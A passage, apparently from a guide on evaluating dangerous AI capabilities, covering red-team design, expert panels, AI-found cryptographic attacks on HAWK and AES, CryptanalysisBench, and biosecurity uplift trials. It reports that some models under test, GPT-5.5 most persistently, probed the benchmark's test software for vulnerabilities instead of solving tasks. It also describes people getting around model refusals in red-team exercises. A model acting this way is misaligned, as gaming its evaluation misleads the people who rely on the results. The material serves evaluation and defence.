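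A red team's instructions also limit what it can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions and kept its method the same through 22,500 attacks. Both very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples and less often when they defined the harm. People may respond differently from an AI attacker, but an organiser could reasonably run one broad pass and one narrow one. Feffer and colleagues also recommend publishing the instructions, since readers who don't know where the team looked can learn little from a report that it found nothing.

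The final report should describe the panel in enough detail for a reader to spot what it lacked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, contains sample wording for an imaginary panel of eight: four senior academics, two people with professional experience in biodefence and two specialists in evaluating biological capabilities. They reach consensus after three rounds. A joint review should also report how its panel members disagreed before the first round and who remained unconvinced after the last. If they disagree about how likely something is, structured probability estimates record this better than adjectives do.

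### Signs of trouble

The organiser can spot deference by comparing reviewers' judgements from before and after the meeting. Reviewers who changed their judgement because of an argument can repeat it, but those who deferred to a senior colleague usually can't, and they tend to write something like "I accept my colleague's view" in the revised judgement.

Shared funding is harder to see, because reviewers with different employers may depend on the same sponsor. The organiser should ask who pays, who holds the data and who can stop publication. Amazon staff and outside specialists from Nemesys Insights co-wrote a study of an Amazon model. They found that the model gave material help with radiological plans. After adding safeguards, they reported that it no longer crossed their thresholds. They had fixed their criteria in advance, which left less room to reach a convenient answer, and they published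 the unfavourable first result. Still, a repeat of the study by people Amazon didn't choose would add more than extra experts would under the same arrangement.

Most people who know a subject well have said something about it in public, so reviewers with prior commitments are acceptable if they can name a finding that would change their minds. Missing subfields are the hardest problem to notice because the people who would object aren't among the reviewers. Two signs of a missing subfield are a statement that every reviewer supports with the same citation and the use of the word "presumably".

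### The mirror-life group

The best public example of fields working together on a danger comes from biology rather than AI. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in the journal Science, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned about bacteria that don't yet exist. Many biological molecules can take a left- or right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same form of each kind. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. According to JCVI, a genomics institute, the warning came with a 300-page technical report and had 38 authors in nine countries. Their fields included synthetic biology, human, animal and plant immunology, microbial ecology, evolutionary biology, the search for life on other planets, and biosecurity.

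No one of these fields could have reached the conclusion by itself. On the synthetic biology, the group judged that creating mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments. On the immunology, it judged that defences that recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules might fail to respond. On the ecology, it judged that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack mirror ones. The last two judgements were both needed to establish a widespread threat, because a microbe that evades immune systems but can't survive outdoors would mainly endanger laboratory staff, and one that survives outdoors but infects nothing would pose little danger. Together, the judgements led the group to a scenario it could not rule out, in which lethal infections spread through many plant and animal species, including humans.

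The biosecurity argument then ruled out safeguards as an easy solution, because they can fail and other people could remove them. Since the group also thought the benefits were limited, it recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety appears. It proposed no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may have medical uses.

Some members had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most of the group began as sceptics. An organiser would want prior commitments like these, because they gave members a strong reason to look for flaws in the argument. But the article doesn't say who changed their minds or which evidence persuaded them. Readers could have seen this if members had recorded sealed judgements from the start. The author list also shows only who agreed to sign, since anyone who remained unpersuaded could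 stay off it. For both reasons, the 38 signatures are much weaker evidence than 38 independent opinions would be.

Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, acknowledged in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there wasn't yet enough information "to make a definitive estimate" of the risk. The recommendation depends more on how bad and irreversible the harm would be than on how likely it is. A critic could accept all the immunology and still doubt the ecological step, which draws a conclusion about whole ecosystems from laboratory evidence about molecules. Adamala and colleagues asked for this kind of scrutiny and planned meetings in 2025 to discuss it.

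### TRAINS

Governments can combine expertise from different fields by having agencies work together. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute formed and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

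In principle this covers most of the fields that a claim about weapons or codes could need, and its members can discuss secrets with one another. But they all answer to the same government, and some have interests of their own. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has both expertise and a stake in any claim about a broken cipher. Outsiders may also be learning less than before. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026), a short item on an investment website, reported that the National Cyber Director had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. If that is right, the public can't see whether the agencies agreed or why.

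### The NNSA and Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, knows what would help someone build a nuclear weapon but can't tell a private company most of it. In April 2024, the agency's staff began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would give away dangerous information. By November they were testing a newer version. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading model had been used in a top secret environment.

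After a year of this, according to Anthropic, the agency drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a secrecy level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Because the agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts generated from the agency's examples. The agency checked the results against the correct labels, and the two sides repeated the process.

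The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. If h is the share of harmful prompts in the test, then 1 − 0.052h = 0.962, so h is about 73%. Real users hardly ever ask about building nuclear weapons, so in real traffic the important measure is how often the classifier flags an innocent conversation. The test was too small to measure this well. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of 80 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second system that reviews flagged conversations together corrected those mistakes. The joining step in this case was the inference from artificial prompts to real ones, which neither partner could check alone.

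The arrangement also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the US government. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (O'Brien and Toropin, Associated Press). An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

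*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one in September, after a judge in California had found in a parallel case that the Pentagon acted illegally. Some joint testing continued after the order. WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a government exercise that used one of the company's models months later. It is unclear what happened to the nuclear red teaming. A reviewer who relies on a partnership like this should get the methods and findings written down, at whatever level of secrecy, while both sides are still cooperating.

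### Which kind of team to use

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured these four kinds of team against one another on the same claim.

| Team | Access | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own | Best: unreleased models, full logs, versions without safeguards | Lowest | Fastest | Moderate, mostly salaries |
| Contracted | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, since the laboratory pays | Slow if it must recruit | High |
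| Government | Secret knowledge, but the model only if the company cooperates or the law compels it | From the company, though not from the government | Slow to set up | High, and public |
| Volunteer | Usually public models and published evidence | From the laboratory, if someone else organises it | Quick for a public event, slow for an expert panel | Low fees, but a lot of organising |

Anthropic's panels mostly worked with an early version of the model that had its safeguards removed, which few outsiders would get. The Amazon figures are a guide to how much work a large study under contract takes. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, who produced roughly 700 plans. Each plan needed at least four expert readings, which made at least 2,800 in total.

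Volunteers are good at finding unexpected failures because they try things that no specialist would think of. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise in late 2024 in which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence let any adult living in the United States enrol for the online qualifying round. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and security professionals as well as AI researchers, and the participants tried to get three language models to break their rules. But volunteers can't judge a claim about a particular cipher or organism unless someone who knows it enrols.

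For most claims, a mixture of reviewers works best. The laboratory's staff run the model, outside specialists decide what to run and judge the results, and someone the laboratory doesn't pay tries to refute the conclusion. Government specialists join when the evidence is secret. Before anyone starts, the outsiders need a written right to publish their dissent, because otherwise the laboratory can leave it out of the report.

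## Checking code-breaking claims by running attacks, reading proofs and estimating costs

Code-breaking is unusual among dangerous capabilities because a good test can sometimes replace the expert panel. If someone claims to recover a cipher's secret keys, a checker can make up a key, hand over whatever an attacker would see, and compare the key that comes back with the original. This comparison takes no training in cryptanalysis. But an attack on a serious cipher may take too long to run, in which case the checker has to rely on weaker evidence and on people who can judge it.

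### Four kinds of evidence

This table starts with the evidence that needs the least trust.

| Evidence | What the checker still has to trust | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A program recovers a secret that the checker chose | That the program had no other way to get the secret | Whether the attack works on larger keys or in real products |
| A machine-checked proof | That the formal statement means what the claimant says it means | Whatever the theorem assumes, and often the cost of the attack |
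| An attack tested in parts | That the parts would work together at full size | The steps that the testers skipped or shrank |
| A cost estimate on paper | The assumptions and the unit of cost | Whether the attack works at all |

The order of these methods does not reflect how important a claim is. A rough estimate about a cipher that banks use might justify an urgent meeting, while a program that breaks a toy cipher is harmless, even though a demonstration in front of witnesses is excellent evidence that it works.

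To rule out cheating, the checker should take a fixed copy of the program, then create the secret on a separate machine and give the program only what the threat model allows. One success is then usually enough, since the chance of guessing even a 24-bit key is one in 16.8 million. For a signature scheme, the checker should ask for a signature on a new message instead of the secret key, because an attacker may find a different key that works just as well. Some attacks only reveal which of two messages was encrypted, which a guesser would get right half the time. For these, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of code-breaking tests for AI models, requires 17 correct answers out of 20, which a guesser would manage about once in 800 attempts.

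A third party can also set the secrets in advance. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered cash prizes for breaking a series of keys for McEliece, an old encryption scheme. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) reports recovering five of them with AI help after the contest had closed. Nobody has to take Saarinen's word for the recoveries, because the official scripts, which Saarinen used to confirm the keys, can check them. One key, labelled 252 because a crude search would take 2^252 steps, took about six minutes to break on a laptop. But a crude search is about the worst method available, and the attack works only for particular settings of the scheme.

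Proofs that only people have read deserve less trust than machine-checked ones. The designers of KINDI, a candidate in an earlier competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof that it would resist a common kind of attack. Fluri and colleagues report that the model Claude Mythos 5 recovered KINDI's secret key with that kind of attack, exposing a false step in the proof.

Estimates made on paper can fail even faster. In June 2026 four cryptographers proposed a fast attack on HAWK, a new signature scheme. The attack relied on four untested assumptions, and one of them failed within ten days, when Saarinen tried to program the attack. Saarinen calls another estimate, for an attack on McEliece, a conjecture with neither convincing evidence nor a refutation, although people were already acting as if it were true.

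### HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), researchers at Leiden and the Dutch institute CWI helped design HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026, NIST moved HAWK, which no product used, into the third round of a competition, praising its performance and asking for more analysis of the assumptions behind its security.

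Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK that the model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in model use. The person running the model knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

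Anthropic also released code that carries out the attack on HAWK-256. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES*, a technical explainer, reports that the code produced a working key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. If the old estimate was right, the same machine would previously have needed about 28,000 years. The timing shows how large an "operation" can be. If each core ran at three billion cycles a second, each of the 2^38 operations took about 14,000 cycles, so nobody could have converted the estimate into hours without a timed run.

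HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions meant for real use, are still too strong to attack in practice. For these versions, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) offers a written proof that anyone able to solve a well-known lattice problem at a certain size could recover a key. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, but the time needed to solve the lattice problem is an estimate. The estimated work, counted in logic gates, fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024.

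Anthropic summarised the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which slightly overstates it. The exponent fell by 41% for HAWK-256, 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. The size of the hardest calculation inside the attack did roughly halve, and that is what HAWK's designers confirmed.

HAWK's designers had seen the attack in June, so they had weeks to study it before Anthropic announced it on NIST's public forum. According to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out independently, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition after about 17 hours. Larger keys could have restored HAWK's security, but it would have lost the speed and small size that made it attractive.

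The withdrawal is strong evidence, perhaps stronger than approval from a neutral expert. The designers knew the scheme better than anyone and had every reason to look for a fault in the attack. One of them, Pulles, had already shown in a paper with van Gent, *HAWK* (2025), that the scheme would lose half its bits of security if an attacker could learn one particular fact about its structure. The designers therefore mainly had to confirm that the model had found a way to learn that fact.

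It is less clear who ran the code. The Hacker News (2026) noted that Anthropic had thanked the designers for helping to verify the result, but hadn't said whether they read the proof, ran the program or both. The publication found no independent rerun, and neither did *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES*. A rerun would take about 355 core-hours, which would probably cost less than $50 to rent, so a newspaper with one technical employee could have commissioned it.

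Cong Ling, a co-author of the failed June attack, wrote on the forum that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis", but one attack on one candidate scheme is weak evidence for a claim about the whole field. Ling's opinion still deserves some weight, because Ling had competed against AI and lost, and colleagues had also used AI to find the fault in the June paper.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles each block of data in repeated steps called rounds. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and Anthropic's second result concerns a weakened version with seven. Researchers often study shortened ciphers to learn how much security margin the full one has. Fluri and colleagues put the best earlier attacks at roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Nasr and Carlini note in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the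 Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the best attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key. Because the number of operations rises so steeply with each added round, a faster attack on seven rounds is poor evidence of danger to the full cipher.

The attack that Claude Mythos Preview improved dates from 2013 and takes as much work as 2^99 AES encryptions. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the improved attack takes as much work as 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 encryptions. Both attacks require the key's owner to first encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough for programmers, streaming that much data at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years.

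The size of the improvement depends on how one counts.

| Measure of cost | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Table lookups, converted into AES encryptions | About 200 to 800 times |
| Measured processor time for the main steps, against the 2013 attack as published | About 360 times |
| The same, after giving the 2013 attack the new optimisations | About 115 times |
| Whichever is largest of messages, work and memory, using 2^105 messages | None |
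| The same, with both attacks adjusted to need fewer messages | About 6.5 times |

All five figures come from Nasr and Carlini's results and are correct. But a reporter who quotes the 800 should know that part of it comes from programming improvements that would also have sped up the old attack. The fourth row is zero because collecting the messages was always the hardest part, and the model didn't make that easier.

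Nobody can run an attack of this size, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in parts. They first ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. A simple search would find such a key with much less computation, so this test showed only that the steps fit together.

They then attacked full-size AES with seven rounds and recovered all 50 planted keys, using two shortcuts. They used their knowledge of the key to pick the rare pair of messages that the attack needs, and they built only the one table entry that should match instead of about 2^88 entries. These runs therefore show that the attack identifies the right answer when it reaches it. Fifty successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, though that would hardly matter for an attack this impractical.

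The shortcuts left it unclear how often wrong answers would match by accident, so Nasr and Carlini tried all 4.3 billion values of four bytes of one key. Only the correct value matched. The attack finds a match by comparing short strings called labels, and they also used three billion random samples to measure how varied these labels are. This exposed a fault in one type of label, which should have carried about 96 bits of information. Its seventh byte depended almost entirely on the first six, which left about 85 bits, fewer than the 91 the attack needed.

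The final attack uses a different type of label, 13 bytes long, which showed no such drop through the seventh byte. The figure for the remaining six bytes is extrapolated. A hidden pattern in those bytes would mean more false matches and more computation.

### Why one result was quick to check

| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Model's work | About 60 hours, including verification | About a week |
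| Cost of using the model | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Can anyone run the whole attack? | Yes, on the smallest version | No |
| Strongest evidence that it works | A recovered key | Tests of its parts |
| Human checking | The designers had it from June and confirmed it | Two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence |

Someone checking the HAWK attack who doubts the mathematics can run the program on a new key. If it produces a working key, the attack works even if the explanation contains mistakes. The AES result can't be checked this way. A wrong count or a hidden pattern in the data could mean the attack needs a thousand times more computation than estimated, even if all the small tests pass, so someone has to examine every assumption behind the estimate.

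Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Its researchers haven't yet worked out exactly how much data the attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover, but they are much more confident in it than in the AES attack because they can choose a random key and watch the program recover it.

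The work took a month partly because the two researchers weren't cryptographers. They spent several hundred hours learning enough of the subject to check the result and write the paper. Specialists would presumably have been faster, but they are scarce, and a model that produced one such result a week would soon occupy all of them. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have finished in about a tenth of the time if software could check this kind of attack without running it.

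Six cryptographers, including two of the three who devised the 2013 attack, commented on a draft. Nasr and Carlini thank them but don't report what they concluded. Two of the six, Orr Dunkelman and Eyal Ronen, also wrote *CryptanalysisBench* with Anthropic staff, so they weren't complete outsiders.

Later comments were mostly about the attack's importance. In *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Callas (2026) called it a real result but "not a big deal", because it works on AES with rounds missing and needs an absurd amount of data. He also doubted that a human could have published it. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* cites the cryptographer Matthew Green's similar view that the attack was a modest improvement of academic interest. None of these comments amounts to a line-by-line check of the attack, and *An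 improved attack on 7-round AES* describes broad independent review as having only just begun.

### What a Lean proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical proofs. A small core program checks every step, so anyone who trusts the core can accept a proof of thousands of lines without reading it. They still have to read the theorem's statement to confirm that it is the theorem the paper needs, because Lean only checks that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions.

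The AES paper contains a good example. In their overview, Nasr and Carlini say that a Lean proof supports the claim that the attack will reject wrong keys. Later they are more careful: "We cannot directly prove the property that we actually need." The theorem differs from that property in two ways:

- It concerns complete labels of 256 bits, whereas the attack stores only the first 13 bytes, or 104 bits.
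- It assumes that wrong guesses produce uniformly random values. Cryptanalysts commonly make this assumption, and the experiments support it, but nobody has proved it.

The first difference, between complete and shortened labels, greatly changes the number of false matches. For complete labels, the theorem limits the expected number in the whole attack to about one eight-millionth, which in practice means none. For shortened labels, the paper's estimate is about one false match in every 4,000 lookups. That makes roughly 2^76 false matches over 2^88 lookups, which a later step has to discard. The theorem is correct and the attack allows for these false matches, but anyone who used the theorem to predict the number of false matches for shortened labels would be wrong by a factor of about 2^99.

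Readers can easily mistake what a formal proof covers. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* states that Lean doesn't prove the complete attack. It describes the Lean theorem as a check of the attack's central identity, but the theorem that Nasr and Carlini print is about false matches.

Comparing the formal statement with the paper is a joining step, and it needs a cryptanalyst and someone fluent in Lean. They could work in this order:

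1. The Lean specialist translates the formal statement into plain English without looking at the paper's version.
2. The cryptanalyst compares the translation with the paper's claim and lists every difference.
3. Together they open each definition that the statement uses, because a reassuring name guarantees nothing about the contents.
4. They list the assumptions, including any placeholder that tells Lean to accept an unfinished step.
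5. They try the definitions on a small case whose answer they already know.

The third step is easy to underestimate. Saarinen gives the example of a Lean theorem by OpenAI about how hard a lattice problem is. The theorem's statement is only three lines long, but most of its meaning lies in definitions stored elsewhere. If one of those definitions is wrong, a valid proof could prove the wrong statement.

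An attempt at formal proof can be useful even when it fails. Saarinen tried to formalise an August 2026 paper on a quantum algorithm related to lattices and found that at least two of its supporting results looked wrong. He expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. That would move some of the checking from reviewers to authors, but reviewers would still have to read the statements being proved.

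### CryptanalysisBench

Researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions built *CryptanalysisBench* to measure how often a model succeeds at code-breaking, which single results like HAWK don't show. It has 191 tasks, each about a different cryptographic scheme. Researchers already knew a practical attack on 49 of the schemes. They knew of no attacks, or only very slow ones, on the other 142, so models try to break these at full strength and in three weakened versions.

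The model gets the scheme's source code, while a separate program holds the secrets and answers only the questions that a real attacker could ask. This separation matters because some models, GPT-5.5 most persistently, spent their remaining time looking for vulnerabilities in the test software when they couldn't break a cipher. The model must submit a program, which the testers rerun on new secrets, so no judge has to decide whether an argument is convincing.

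Each model had two attempts of two hours at each task, and one success was enough.

| Model | Known practical attack | Full strength, no known practical attack | Weakened, easy | Weakened, medium | Weakened, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 8.9% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 7.4% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 6.7% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
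| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% |

The full-strength column looks the most alarming and needs the most careful reading. The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but Fluri and colleagues read the records and found a real flaw in the design of only two, KINDI and SpoC. Two more had gaps in their written specifications, and the other ten had bugs in the sample code that a correct program would avoid. Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose how to weaken many of the schemes, and the changes sometimes introduced an unrelated fault. Eight or nine of each model's wins against weakened versions came from such faults.

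The scores also depend on how much time the model gets. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42, and 75 of the other 142 in at least one version, up from 61. In most of the tasks it solved only in the longer run, it had found the weakness in the shorter run but hadn't finished a working program. A low score may reflect a short deadline more than a lack of ability.

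Memorisation is harder to rule out because nearly all the known attacks are in the public literature. On one task, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks existed but that it "must work from first principles". As a control, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. That attack can work with 11 samples of a certain kind. Some models recovered the secret with 25 or more samples, but none succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method. So the models can do some cryptanalysis that they haven't memorised, though less than their scores on older schemes suggest.

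The table leaves out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked the tests. It also leaves out Mythos Preview, the model behind the HAWK and AES attacks.

Requiring every attack to run is the benchmark's greatest strength and also its main limit. Seven-round AES is one of its long-term targets, but Anthropic's improvement would score nothing because no program can finish 2^89 steps. Models could keep getting better at attacking the most important ciphers for a long time before the benchmark's scores rose.

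## Checking biological claims with test scores, participant trials and laboratory work

Evaluators can safely check a code-breaking claim by trying the attack on a made-up key, but they have no equally safe way to test a biological weapon. They instead test something less dangerous, such as a model's answers to exam questions or a novice's success with a harmless virus, and infer what they can about the dangerous capability. This table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. Its last column is a matter of judgement.

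| Evidence | Joining step | Who tends to miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Something that knows the facts can help with the work | Machine-learning specialists, who may take a high score for practical skill |
| Troubleshooting questions written by experts | A novice would get the same help as the expert who wrote the question | Biologists, who forget how much they had to know to ask it |
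| Graded written plans | A plan that reads well would work | Each grader, about the half of the plan outside their own field |
| Controlled trials with people | Attackers would do about as well as the participants | Biologists, who may not know how fast models improve |
| Harmless laboratory tasks | Success with a harmless stand-in would carry over to a dangerous organism | Machine-learning specialists, who can't see what the stand-in leaves out |

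One study can supply several kinds of evidence. The most informative trial described below gave people harmless laboratory tasks and compared those who had access to AI models with those who didn't.

### Test scores

Knowledge questions mostly measure what a model remembers, much of which is in textbooks. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is harder because it also includes questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has since tested an unreleased model that outscored every expert in the comparison. Once a model does that, comparison with the experts can no longer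 measure how much better the next model is.

A checker should find out which questions a test score covers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a version of one test that has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. The report gives results for only the other 107 and warns against treating them as a score for the whole test. On a similar test about human pathogens, the human experts each answered questions chosen to match their expertise, while the model's score covers the full set.

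Even a fair comparison with experts doesn't show what a novice would gain. An expert wrote each question in technical language and included the details that matter. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, or may not notice a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examined this problem by giving 57 novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the virology test. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. The uplift was still large, but the study measured it only for answering questions and analysing data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be substantially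 greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

Newer tests use records from real laboratories. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the evidence available to a laboratory at 20 points in its past work and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. Experienced biologists could supply such hints more often than novices, who usually couldn't, which is a reason to expect more uplift for experts. The scores may slightly understate the agents' ability, because agents earned credit for matching the laboratory's actual decisions and other choices might have been just as good. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab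 science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because the images in scientific papers are tidier than what researchers see every day.

### Written plans and the RAND study

In 2023 the research organisation RAND asked teams of three to play attackers and write plans for a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, report that 12 teams worked on four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and a language model. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

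Four specialists in biology and four in security graded the plans on a nine-point scale. They scored separately, met to discuss their reasons and then scored again. RAND combined the two fields using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. A plan that scores 5 in one field and 1 in the other gets 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 in both gets 3. This method suits attacks that need both the biology and the operation to succeed, because it keeps a high biology score from masking a very low security score.

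The plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of −0.22. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). RAND published no confidence interval, but its reported t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.45 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The models could therefore have made the plans somewhat worse or somewhat better.

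The top of that interval is more informative than the p-value. Adding 0.8 to the internet-only average gives 4.3, which on RAND's scale still describes a plan with multiple flaws. The data are therefore evidence against 2023 models having turned an average team's plan into a workable one. They are much weaker evidence about an unusually capable team. RAND added one team that was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, and it wrote the best plan, scoring 5.24. But its members appear to have succeeded by reading the scientific literature. Also, only four graders scored their plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

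In its announcement, RAND said that language models don't increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024) objected that this went beyond the evidence, because the teams only wrote plans. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in places in the report itself, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

Amazon's later study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, shows why evaluations need a control group. One group planned with the model from the start, another had only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise. Grading the model's answers alone would have suggested danger for all four kinds of weapon, since by one measure it gave expert-level instructions for each, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans.

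### The dispute over OpenAI's footnote

In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person spent a few hours on five written tasks, and experts who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that average accuracy rose with the model by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. It called this "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant, although according to a footnote, a single test of total accuracy would have been significant.

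The conflict comes from the Bonferroni correction. A researcher who runs many tests will probably find something by luck, so the correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must reach 0.005. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because the study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. The correction makes false alarms less likely but missed dangers more likely, and OpenAI itself wrote that missed dangers could have much worse consequences in this kind of test.

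Marcus was right that "at most" needed better support. If the footnote refers to the experts' 0.88-point rise, the standard error was no more than about 0.52, and a 95% interval would reach no higher than about 1.9 points. The true uplift could therefore have been twice as large as the one OpenAI observed. The write-up gives no interval, so readers had to choose between "mild" and "not significant".

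Some of his other arguments were weaker. He pointed out that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the model group happened to contain better biologists, all five results would tend to favour it. He also noted that four of 25 experts with the model passed a high mark on one task, against one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to the model group would occur about one time in six.

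The study also does not show that experts gain more than students, because the difference between the two groups could come from the version of GPT-4 each used rather than from expertise. The experts had a special version that answered risky questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

Walsh raised the problem that anyone who missed an early step got no points for the steps that depended on it, even if those steps were correct. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to measure whether a plan would work, because one missing step can ruin it. But the score can fail to reflect real improvement in the rest of the answer.

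### What a small trial can't show

The power of a trial is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone and 10% with a model. Doubling their chances would matter a great deal if the task were dangerous.

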